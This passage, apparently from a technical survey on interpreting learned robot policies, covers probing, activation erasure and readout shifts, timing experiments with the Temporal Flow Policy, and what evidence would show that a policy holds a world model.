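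Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares their results for the direction and for the whole layer. Patching the direction reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Such an edit need not be unusually large, so checking its size won't reveal the problem. In the two-unit example, the edit has length 1.41, which is less than the natural difference of 2 between the two states. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

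Editing activations along a ridge probe's weights is less likely to disturb normally silent units than editing along a direction trained to change behaviour. Ridge regression gives a weight of exactly zero to any unit that never varies in the training data, so the edit doesn't change that unit. Random control directions may change such units, so a fairer control would draw its directions from those along which the activations vary.

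### Erasing the decoded information

Erasure removes the decoded variable and changes the rest of the activations as little as possible. If the policy uses time since the flash, then after that variable is erased, when the robot starts should no longer depend on when the flash occurred, but the robot should still keep its balance.

Removing activity along the probe's weight vector often leaves enough information for a new probe to predict the same variable. Suppose two units encode the elapsed time t, which has a variance of 1 s², and each adds independent noise, with variances of 0.1 s² and 0.4 s². The best linear probe weights the units 4 to 1, because the first is less noisy, and reaches an R² of 0.93. If the researcher removes all activity along (4, 1), only activity along (−1, 4) remains, and a new probe can still predict t with an R² of 0.58.

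Iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out* (2020), deals with this by repeatedly training a linear classifier, removing the directions it relies on, and training another on what is left. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time, continuing until the classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common class, and measured how much BERT's accuracy fell.

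The first of two controls removed as many random directions as the original erasure did. The second gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the layers that followed. If accuracy recovers in the second control, the loss probably came from removing that property and not from damage to other information.

A probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy and the starts of phrases with 85%. Erasing parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing the starts of phrases did not lower it, so the later computation apparently didn't need them, even though they were easy to decode. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much erasing a property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

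Both controls have weaknesses. Giving parts of speech back raised accuracy to 97.3%, higher than before the erasure, so some of the recovery must have come from the retraining and the extra input. Removing many directions also destroys a lot of other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for grammatical relations. The method needed 779 projections and left accuracy at 8.7%. The same number of random projections left it at only 4.7%, so the test could not show that BERT uses grammatical relations.

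Mean projection gave a clearer result. It removes one direction per class, computed from the difference between the average activations of that class and of all the others. Removing 41 such directions lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions.

Elapsed time has no classes, but its covariance with each unit can take the place of the class averages. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes this covariance zero with the smallest possible change to the activations. If the researcher knows the true value y at every step, as in simulation, the formula is

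h′ = h − c (y − ȳ) / Var(y),

where the vector c holds the covariance of each unit with y. No linear probe can then do better than always guessing ȳ. In the example with two noisy units, c is (1, 1), and the formula subtracts t from both units and leaves only their noise.

Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a variable, and later layers may restore the variable from those traces or from other inputs. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A recurrent policy could restore elapsed time too, so the researcher should erase it at every step and probe again in later layers.

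Makelov and colleagues also mention evidence that language models have backup components, which become active only when the usual component fails. If the robot still starts on time after an erasure, its policy may be getting elapsed time from another part of the network.

### Shifting the readout

Shifting the readout allows the most precise prediction. If the readout is w·h, adding

δw / ‖w‖²

to the activations raises it by exactly δ. Take w = (3, 4) and a shift of δ = 2 s. Then ‖w‖² is 25, and the edit is (0.24, 0.32), which raises the readout by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2 s. No shorter edit does this. A suitable control is (−0.32, 0.24), which has the same length, 0.4, and leaves the readout unchanged. In a network with 128 units, a random direction whose length matches a 2-second edit typically moves the readout by only about 0.2 s.

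A half-second shift should make the robot start half a second earlier, a one-second shift should make it start one second earlier, and a negative shift should make it start later. Graded effects in both directions are much harder to explain as damage than a single early start.

In a recurrent network, how often the researcher needs to make an edit depends on whether it changes the recurrent state. A single edit to a counter in that state lasts for the rest of the wait, so repeating it at each of 50 steps would add 50 times the intended amount. An edit only to the copy sent to later layers, as in silencing a unit, disappears at the next step and needs repeating.

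The direction w may also differ from the direction c in which the activations move as time passes. The probe for the two noisy units has weights of 0.74 and 0.19, so a 2-second shift along w adds 2.54 to the first unit and 0.64 to the second, whereas 2 seconds of real time add 2 to each. After the shift along w, a policy that depends mostly on the second unit would start much less than 2 seconds early. The researcher can instead add δc/(w·c), which also raises the readout by 2 seconds but adds 2.16 to both units.

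Buurmeijer and colleagues used the formula δw/‖w‖² to move a readout just inside a target range, and made no edit when the readout was already in that range. They point out that this guarantees the value of the readout but not the robot's behaviour. When they shifted a readout for how a real arm controlled by π0.5 would grasp a mug of coffee, the share of grasps by the handle rose from 14% to 74%.

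That is a large effect on real behaviour. They compared it with prompts and another steering method, but not with random edits of equal length, which sometimes worked even in the Sokoban experiments.

If a shift has no effect, it may have been too small, or the policy may read the variable from another layer or in a nonlinear form.

### The Temporal Flow Policy

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, combined a probe for elapsed time with interventions on the clock and on memory. Their Temporal Flow Policy learns by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. It also receives the measured interval Δ since its last observation, so it doesn't have to infer how long a step lasts. Each memory unit follows

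h_n = e^(−Δ/τ) h_{n−1} + (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)) ĥ_n,

where the network computes the target ĥ_n and the time constant τ from the current observation and the previous memory. The longer the interval, the closer the unit moves to its target. The memory then guides an existing action generator, either π0.5 or Diffusion Policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

In the Delayed Passage task, a cue appears for 0.6 s at a random moment, and the robot must cross a passage 6 to 9 s after the cue starts. In Timed Button Press, it must hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 s. In all the training data, observations were 0.1 s apart.

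The researchers fitted a ridge probe to the frozen memory of the Diffusion Policy version while it processed recorded demonstrations. They fitted the probe on 128 episodes and scored it on 32 others, using four moments from each. The target for Delayed Passage was the time since the cue, after the cue had disappeared.

| What the probe reads | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Current observation | 1.31 s |
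| Episode clock | 0.83 s |
| Memory | 0.04 s |

The memory clearly records when the cue came. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained memory, which might do well too because its units would also hold fading traces of the cue.

To test whether actions depend on the supplied intervals, Liang and colleagues multiplied them by a constant while the robot and the task ran at normal speed. If the policy crosses once its memory has registered a certain number of seconds, the real wait should change in inverse proportion to that constant. Any wait within the permitted window of 6 to 9 s would become 12 to 18 s when the intervals are halved and 3 to 4.5 s when they are doubled, so the policy would always cross outside the window.

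The results fit this prediction. With both action generators, halving the intervals made the crossing later in all 50 paired trials, doubling them made it earlier in all 50, and success fell to zero in both conditions. The timing shifts are better evidence than the failures, because almost any damage would cause failures. The intervals can reach the action generator only through the memory, so the memory must carry the effect.

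Clearing the memory at every observation also reduced success to zero. A single reset six seconds into the episode reduced it from 97.3% to 40.0% in the Diffusion Policy version. Some of the remaining successes may be luck, since a robot with no record of the cue could still cross within the three-second window. A reset before the cue would show how much harm a reset does by itself, but Liang and colleagues don't report one.

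Neither intervention targets the direction that the probe reads. Running the probe during the trials with altered intervals could connect its readout to the robot's behavior. If the readout is about the same each time the robot starts to cross, whatever the intervals, the probe is probably reading the time that the policy uses. A more direct test would be to shift the readout by 2 s and check whether the robot crosses 2 s early.

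### Counting observations or measuring seconds

Liang and colleagues also trained policies that used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, as memory and received no information about the intervals. With Diffusion Policy, the GRU succeeded in 92.0% of Delayed Passage trials at 10 observations per second but only 4.0% at 5 per second, although the required wait in seconds was the same.

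A policy that counts observations would fail in this way. If it crosses on the 70th observation after the cue, it waits 7 s at 10 Hz and 14 s at 5 Hz. But the unfamiliar gaps between images might also have disrupted the network. Two irregular schedules help distinguish these explanations. With jitter, the interval between images varied randomly from 0.05 to 0.2 s. With dropout, it was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 s.

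The table compares the GRU with the Temporal Flow Policy, both used with Diffusion Policy. In the "fixed" column, the Temporal Flow Policy received an interval of 0.1 s at every step, whatever the true interval, so it could only count observations. The third column gives the average waits of a policy that counts between 60 and 90 observations, the range that succeeds at 10 Hz.

| Schedule | Average interval | Wait if counting | GRU | Temporal Flow Policy, fixed | Temporal Flow Policy, measured |
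|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 6 to 9 s | 92.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Jitter | 0.125 s | 7.5 to 11.3 s | 50.0% | 32.7% | 98.7% |
| Dropout | 0.18 s | 10.8 to 16.2 s | 5.3% | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 Hz | 0.2 s | 12 to 18 s | 4.0% | 0.7% | 96.7% |

The GRU did far better with jitter than at a steady 5 Hz, the opposite of what we would expect if irregular gaps were the problem. Its success falls as the average interval grows, in the same pattern as the known counter's, so the GRU most likely counts observations. The times of its failed crossings would provide a further check, because if it counts, they should come about twice as late at 5 Hz as at 10 Hz.

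A good probe score does not reveal this weakness. With π0.5, a probe that read both the GRU's memory and the episode clock predicted the time since the cue with a root-mean-square error of 0.10 s, compared with 1.57 s for a probe that read only the clock. Yet the success rate of the GRU policies with π0.5 also fell from about 90% to about 5% when the observation rate halved. The researchers fitted their probes only at 10 Hz, and data from a single rate cannot distinguish counting observations from measuring seconds.

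Applying the probe at 5 Hz without refitting it would distinguish a memory that counts observations from one that tracks elapsed time. Eight seconds after the cue, the probe would read about 4 s if the memory counts observations. Refitting the probe at 5 Hz would hide the difference, because the new weights would assign 0.2 s to each observation.

Supplying the measured interval to the GRU as an extra input hardly helped. Its success rate with Diffusion Policy still fell from 90.0% to 5.3%. This input was always 0.1 s during training, so the network could not learn what any other value means.

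The Temporal Flow Policy works at new intervals because its designers built the interval's effect into the update rule. A state-space memory, another recurrent design that scales its updates by the interval, also worked at new intervals, scoring 96.7% at 10 Hz and 94.7% at 5 Hz. These results are therefore evidence more about the architectures than about what a policy learns from training, and a GRU trained on varied intervals might also do well.

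The tests on a real arm don't settle this either. With Diffusion Policy, the Temporal Flow Policy steeped tea for the right time in 65% of trials, compared with 15% for a policy without persistent memory. If observations arrived at a steady rate, a policy that counts them might have done just as well.

### Which claims the results permit

The table assumes that the researcher has tested the probe on new episodes and that each intervention is strong enough to have an effect.

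| Probe | Intervention | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Beats its baselines | None | The variable is decodable |
| Beats its baselines | Changing the input or body changes behaviour as predicted, and the control change does not | Behaviour depends on the variable, perhaps through other activations |
| Beats its baselines | A memory reset spoils the behaviour, and an earlier reset does not | The policy needs something that it stored between the two reset times |
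| Beats its baselines | Shifting the readout changes behaviour by the predicted amount, and random edits of equal size do not | The policy uses the variable from these activations, in the situations tested |
| Beats its baselines | Erasing or shifting the variable does no more than random edits | The variable is decodable, with no evidence of use at this point in the network |
| Beats its baselines | Patching one direction works, but patching the whole state does not | The edit can control the policy, but may not reflect how it normally works |
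| Does not beat the current observation | Changing the input changes behaviour as predicted | The policy responds to the variable, with no evidence that it remembers it |

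## What a readout shows about a learned world model

A policy can pass all the tests described so far and still lack a world model. Suppose a probe detects a weak knee from the policy's activations far more accurately than any baseline, and shifting the readout changes the robot's gait by the predicted amount. These results would show that the policy uses an estimate of the knee's strength, but not that it can predict what would happen if the robot pushed hard with that leg.

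### Definitions of a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from models of physical dynamics to video generators and learned simulators, and adds that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every policy contains a world model, no probe result could count for or against the claim that a particular policy has one.

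Narrower definitions differ on whether a world model has to predict anything. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines a world model in terms of latent variables, the hidden quantities behind the data that a network receives. Li and colleagues require only that a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the activations, plus some conditions that rule out trivial cases. The table applies three of these conditions to the walking robot.

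| Condition | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | States that an equally simple function could read from the input | The knee angle, which a joint sensor supplies |
| Emergent | States that an equally simple function could read from the output | The command the policy is about to give |
| Causal | States that make no difference to the output | A clock that serves only the value estimate |

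They call a world model local if it works only in some situations, and they suspect a local model is the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems.

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks. Li and colleagues cite Takens's proof that if a system follows fixed rules and has n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings from a single sensor are generally enough to reconstruct its whole state. A freely swinging pendulum has two variables, angle and velocity, so five readings of the angle are enough. A policy that receives a window of past joint readings may therefore already have the body's state in its input, though perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't read. The fair baseline for such a policy is an equally simple probe on the same window.

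*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This agrees with the definition in the survey *World Models*. The stricter definition is more useful for policies, because an agent has to predict the results of its actions in order to plan, and a record of the present state alone doesn't supply those predictions.

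### The present state and the results of actions

A readout of posture or elapsed time estimates the present. The robot in the earlier example moves along a line with acceleration a = r·u, where u is the command and r is the ratio of motor gain to mass. If r is 0.5, a command of 4 accelerates the robot at 2 m/s² and a command of 2 accelerates it at 1 m/s². A world model would predict the result of any command. But a policy trained always to accelerate at 2 m/s² needs only the rule u = 2/r, so the network doesn't have to compute the results of commands the robot doesn't give. A probe for r could score equally well on this policy and on one with a full world model.

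Elapsed time is even weaker evidence of a world model, because time passes whatever the agent does. Time matters to a world model only in combination with something the agent controls. For example, the foraging agent of Labash and colleagues needs at least four steps to get home before dark. It would have a small world model of its day if it predicted that leaving now gets it home in daylight and that leaving three steps later doesn't. But an internal rhythm could trigger the trip home at the right phase without any such prediction, and a probe would find the time of day in both cases.

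### The inference, premise by premise

An argument from a probe to a world model needs several premises:

1. The variable is decodable, beyond what the baselines can explain.
2. The policy uses the variable.
3. This use involves predicting the results of possible actions.
4. The predictions hold for unfamiliar bodies, durations and goals.
5. Therefore, the agent has a world model of that part of its situation.

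To show that a variable is decodable, a probe must score higher than the usual baselines and higher than a probe on any window of readings the policy receives. This requirement should apply only to variables that the policy has to infer, such as the strength of a motor. It would exclude everything the robot senses directly, yet a world model can include sensed variables. For example, a robot with a sensor in its knee can still predict where a push will move the knee. For a sensed variable, the argument can start by showing that the policy uses it.

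Evidence that a model uses a representation comes from interventions whose effects the researcher predicted in advance. Richens and colleagues warn that this evidence risks circular reasoning. An agent that responds sensibly to an edited representation is behaving well under a change to its world, and earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have a causal world model. Assuming that the agent will respond sensibly therefore assumes that it has a world model. But an experiment measures the response and may find none. For example, erasing information about where phrases start from BERT's representations left its predictions intact. The warning does apply to a researcher who tries many edits and reports only those that worked.

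Prediction is the hardest premise to support. A probe can recover an action's result from a policy's activations even if the policy never predicted that result. Suppose we save the state of the simulator, try each action from there, and probe the activations for each result. In the example of the robot on a line, half a second of command 4 from rest gives a speed of 2r, and half a second of command 2 gives a speed of r. Any policy that encodes r linearly will pass this test, because the probe can multiply r by a constant to get each speed.

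Editing the predicted result of a single action would give better evidence. If the policy compares predicted results, changing the prediction so that a hard push with the weak knee ends in a fall should make the policy favor other actions, while its estimate of the knee stays the same. No experiment on a walking robot described so far has done this. The closest result comes from the Sokoban agent, whose readouts sometimes change from an impossible route to one that works.

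A policy might not need to predict, because training can build the consequences into a direct rule, such as "weak knee, shorter stride". Richens and colleagues trace this view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations. A direct rule and a prediction may be impossible to tell apart on familiar tasks, but they can differ on an unfamiliar one. The rule covers only the situations in which training shaped it, whereas a prediction of how the knee will respond is useful for any goal that involves the knee.

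The argument therefore depends largely on the premise about unfamiliar cases. A researcher can test that premise by trying the policy with bodies outside the training range, waits of new lengths, and goals that require the same knowledge for another purpose. Liang and colleagues' GRU policy shows why such tests are necessary. A probe could accurately read elapsed seconds from its memory when observations came at the training rate, but the policy failed when they came half as often.

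No real agent passes such tests everywhere, so the premise can hold only for a part of the agent's situation, and the conclusion should be limited to the transitions that the tests covered. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves something close to this for agents that act only on the current state and the goal. However low the bar is set, any such agent that is less than optimal will fall below it on some sufficiently long goal, because small weaknesses compound. An agent that is 99% as reliable as the best possible one at a single step is less than 1% as reliable on a goal that repeats the step 500 times.

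Even many correct predictions don't strictly show that an agent has learned a world model. The agent could make them using separate rules that contradict one another elsewhere, so the predictions also have to be consistent with one another.

### A model recovered from behaviour

Richens and colleagues reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices, which avoids the difficulty of finding predictions in its activations. They assume a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the state fully, receives a goal as input, and acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice among several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best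 possible agent.

A hypothetical example shows how choices reveal a probability. Suppose a robot clears a kerb 30% of the time when it pushes off with its weak leg. The researcher lets the robot choose whether its goal for the next ten attempts, all with this same push, is to clear the kerb at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it chose.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
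|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most r |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An optimal agent switches between r = 2 and r = 3. Someone who knows only where it switched can infer that the push succeeds between about 26% and 36% of the time. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which widens the range.

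In general, the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent and an event with a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. If the agent succeeds half as often as an optimal one, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.14, so even a mediocre agent's behavior on long goals is quite informative. The bound is less useful for rare events. For an optimal agent at depth 51 and an event with a probability of 0.01, it is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned anything about a slip that happens once in a hundred steps.

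Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For a one-step goal, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, which doesn't require estimating how likely that is.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

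Unlike probing activations, this method needs only the policy's responses to goals. It therefore works on a network whose activations nobody can inspect, and it needs no fitted probe, which might supply the answer itself. However, it doesn't show where the network stores the information, and Richens and colleagues state that it shows that the policy contains a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A probe may also find knowledge that this method misses, for instance when an agent has an accurate model but plans badly.

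Few of the robot policies in earlier examples meet the assumptions. The quadruped of Gravina and colleagues receives a commanded speed, not a choice between sequences of subgoals, and it can't observe which joints have failed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of the state. But the extension relies on goals about the true state of the world, which an agent can achieve even when its observations don't show that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent need not represent the underlying world. A robot whose goals concern only its joint readings might therefore never need to represent how strong its motors are.

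*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) objects that the class of goals in the original theorem "feels unnatural". It studies policies that are optimal for a single reward, which contain only part of the information about their environment. Most walking policies are closer to this case, so their choices should reveal the dynamics that matter for walking and perhaps little else.

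*World Models in Pieces* offers a compromise, a bound for one transition at a time that needs good performance only on goals about that transition:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.3, n = 10 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.08, while the bound of Richens and colleagues gives 0.23. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, because it certifies a transition by checking that this probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore audit an agent in a simulator, where the true probabilities are available, but it can't discover the dynamics of an unknown world.

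### A model recovered from value estimates

Some agents learn action values, which contain more detail than their choices. The action value Q_g(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g. If each action has a single definite result s′, accurate values satisfy

Q_g(s, a) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′),

where r_g is the reward for goal g and V_g(s′) is the expected return from the new state. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, solve this for s′. They keep the agent's values fixed and adjust a candidate model of the world until its predicted next states fit the equation.

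Values for a single goal may not be enough to identify the square an action leads to. In a maze with a reward only at the exit and a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.73 means that the action leads to a square three steps from the exit, and there may be many such squares. Values for several goals give several distances, which together can identify one square.

Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-joint arm to four fingertip positions. The extracted model was very accurate, even for joint velocities, on which no reward directly depended. Low error alone is weak evidence that the model captures how the arm moves, because the arm moves little in one step and a model that predicted no change would also have fairly low error. The researchers therefore trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These did almost as well as optimal policies on new goals,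 such as reaching a given joint velocity, which no policy could learn in a model where nothing changes.

Some of this accuracy might come from the extraction method. In a second task, a car on a hill, agents trained on positions and agents trained on velocities yielded models about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their error, which could come from the extraction method used for both. In the arm experiments, which compared agents of different sizes, agents with higher returns tended to yield more accurate models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98), which suggests that the method doesn't account for all of the accuracy.

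This is strong evidence that value estimates can imply a body's dynamics in some detail, but not that the agent predicts anything while it acts. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest value, which it can do without working out which state comes next. The method also requires action values and a fully observed state. A robot that infers its own motor strength doesn't fully observe its state, and in many cases it has no action values either.

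### Good routes from a wrong map

Correct predictions don't guarantee a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 on routes through New York City. They generated the routes from the start and end points of taxi rides, using shortest paths, noisy shortest paths or random walks. The networks could plan routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from each network's routes bore little resemblance to the real one, and the networks' planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

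These networks are sequence models, which learn to continue routes like those in their training data. They don't drive the routes or receive a reward for arriving, so the result doesn't apply directly to policies trained by reinforcement learning. It is more relevant to policies that imitate demonstrations, such as MolmoBot, because they also learn from examples.

The taxi result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires success on a wide range of goals. The taxi networks succeeded on ordinary routes but failed on detours, so they were not general enough for the theorem to guarantee an accurate map. A walking robot tested only on flat ground could have an equally incoherent model of its own body.

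One can test whether a world model is coherent by bringing the robot into the same situation in two ways. For example, the robot might detect its weak knee by climbing a slope in one episode and by carrying a load in another. If both episodes end with the robot in the same posture on the same floor, a coherent model would predict the same result for the same push. If the policy compensates correctly after the slope but not after the load, it has probably learned two separate corrections, even if a probe trained on both kinds of episode decodes the knee's condition correctly in each.

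In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues propose a different test, the inductive bias probe. They adapt a pretrained network to many small artificial datasets, each consistent with a suspected world model, and examine how it generalizes to new inputs. If the network has learned the suspected model, it should generalize in ways consistent with that model's states. They prefer this to inspecting the network's internal mechanisms, which may not reflect how it behaves on new data.

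A network can also have a partly correct model and rely on something else for some decisions. Li and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still uses brittle rules of thumb in its predictions. A successful intervention on the board model would be evidence that the network uses it, but it would explain only some of the network's moves.

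### Agents with a separate transition model

Some agents have a transition model by design. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) divides the agent into a large network that learns to model the world and a small controller that learns to act using that model. Such an agent has a component that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction, so researchers don't need a probe to establish that it predicts the results of actions. The open questions are which parts of the world the model's states include and how accurate its predictions are.

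Designs differ in how they decide what to include. DreamerV3 trains its internal states partly by reconstructing the camera image from them, which pushes the model to keep whatever is visible. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) doesn't reconstruct the image. Its encoder E turns each observation o_t into a latent state z_t, and its predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and the action:

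z_t = E(o_t), ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t).

Training makes ẑ_{t+1} match z_{t+1}. The encoder could achieve this by giving every observation the same latent state, so designers add a term that keeps the latent states spread out.

That term doesn't ensure that the latent states include what the agent needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a world with two balls. One ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while the other moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the controlled ball to a target without touching the other ball. For pairs of images, the researchers compared the distance between the latent states with how far each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and −0.0008 for the controlled one, so distances between latent states barely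 reflected the movement of the ball that is the nearest thing this agent has to a body. Planning failed.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the position of only one ball, but their measure doesn't quite establish this. It mostly reflects the directions of greatest variation, as does the similarity measure that Merel and colleagues used on the virtual rodent, so a linear probe might still read the controlled ball's position.

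This agent's planner searches for the actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the latent state of the goal image. Suppose one latent coordinate tracks the bouncing ball over a range of 10, and another tracks the controlled ball over a range of 0.1. Moving the controlled ball across its whole range changes the squared distance by at most 0.01, compared with up to 100 for the bouncing ball. A probe could still decode the controlled ball's position, but the planner would make almost no use of it.

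Their remedy is a small network that learns, during training, to recover the positions and sizes of important objects from the latent states. The training signal also reaches the predictor, so predicted states have to contain this information too. Planning success improved substantially in worlds where the original model had left out important information. Probing the trained model for those positions would mostly confirm that the training had worked, as with probing for payload in a walking policy that receives a payload estimate.

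To test what such a model predicts, a researcher can fit a probe on the latent states of real observations, freeze it, and apply it to predicted states. If the probe were fitted on the predicted states instead, it could learn to correct the predictor's errors. The researcher then starts from one real state, has the model predict the results of several action sequences, and compares the probe's readings with what the simulator does under the same actions. The baseline predicts that nothing moves. If the controlled ball moves 2 cm per step in a straight line, the baseline is off by 2 cm after one step and 20 cm after ten, so the comparison should cover several time spans. The researcher should also check that the readings change when only the actions do, since a model could predict the bouncing ball perfectly without using the actions.

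An accurate world model may still play no part in a given decision. Dreamer-style agents, for example, learn their policy from sequences that the model generates, but the trained policy can choose each action without looking ahead. A separate intervention is needed to test whether the policy relies on predicted results when it acts.

A robot self-model is a transition model of the body alone, which predicts the next posture from the present posture and a command. Kumar and colleagues trained a module to estimate body properties, but it isn't a self-model because it doesn't predict what a command will do. Zhu and colleagues mention PSG-JEPA, which is closer to a self-model and uses joint readings and changes in joint state to train its latent states.

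Changing a robot's body shows whether its self-model can adapt. If the forearm becomes 6 cm longer, a self-model with fixed weights and no memory will keep making the same errors about where the hand ends up. One with a recurrent state could reduce its errors after a few movements. In that case, a probe for forearm length would be worth fitting, because researchers could compare its readout with the improvement in the predictions. Researchers can also test whether the policy relies on the self-model by feeding the policy false predictions. If a false prediction has the hand stopping 5 cm short of a cup, a policy that relies on the self-model should reach about 5 cm further.

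### Representation, error and understanding

Some philosophical accounts say that representation requires more than being decodable but less than being understood. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), and Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), hold that an internal state represents something only if the system uses it and it can be wrong. The possibility of error separates a representation from a mere effect. Suppose an engineer repairs a robot's weak knee during a walk, and the robot keeps favouring that leg for several strides. If its recurrent state still indicates a weak knee, the state is now wrong, and that error explains the unnecessary limp.

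An error in the probe's readout isn't enough, because the probe may be wrong while the network is right. The two can be separated by looking at natural errors from trial to trial. Suppose that on some trials the network's internal clock runs ahead by i seconds, so that the robot starts walking i seconds early, and that the probe adds an independent error n of its own. If the researcher plots the start time against the readout's total error, i + n, the slope of the best-fitting line is

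−Var(i) / (Var(i) + Var(n)).

A perfect probe of the clock that the policy uses would give a slope of −1. If the probe's own errors vary as much as the clock's, the slope is −0.5. If the policy ignores the clock, the slope is 0. This test doesn't require editing any activations. However, noise that affects both the readout and the start time could also produce a slope, so the test works best alongside interventions.

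The deflationary view that a decodable variable is only a correlate is correct when a probe is the only evidence for the variable. An engineer could estimate how many hours a robot has walked from the wear on the soles of its feet, but nobody would say that the robot represents those hours. Much of the evidence on elapsed time shows only this kind of correlation, since elapsed time can be decoded even from networks with random weights.

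The view that a readout finds only a correlate becomes less convincing once interventions have worked. When the MolmoBot researchers edited the represented wrist angle, the policy turned the real wrist back to compensate, and calling that angle a mere correlate leaves the correction unexplained. A deflationist can answer that a thermostat also contains a metal strip that bends with temperature and switches the heating, yet few people find it helpful to say the strip represents anything. One can accept the comparison. If a state only has to be used and be capable of error to count as a representation, the thermostat may well qualify, but representation in this sense falls far short of understanding.

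Researchers have not agreed on a test for understanding. Li and colleagues think that asking whether a network understands its input invites confusion, and prefer to ask whether it has a world model by their definition. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what an agent knows. But we can test some of what people ordinarily mean by "understanding". For example, a person who understands that their knee is weak not only limps but also avoids ladders, kicks with the other leg, and expects to fall if they land on the weak one.

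A frozen walking policy cannot show such flexibility, because it outputs only joint commands for walking. But a researcher could adapt it to a new task in a test modeled on the inductive bias probe, for instance by retraining its last layer on a few examples to choose which leg should push open a heavy door. The examples might all involve a weak left knee. If the adapted policy then pushes with the left leg when the right knee is weak, its representation of the body is useful for more than walking. If it always pushes with the right leg, it has learned only to choose that leg, even if a probe can read the strength of both knees.
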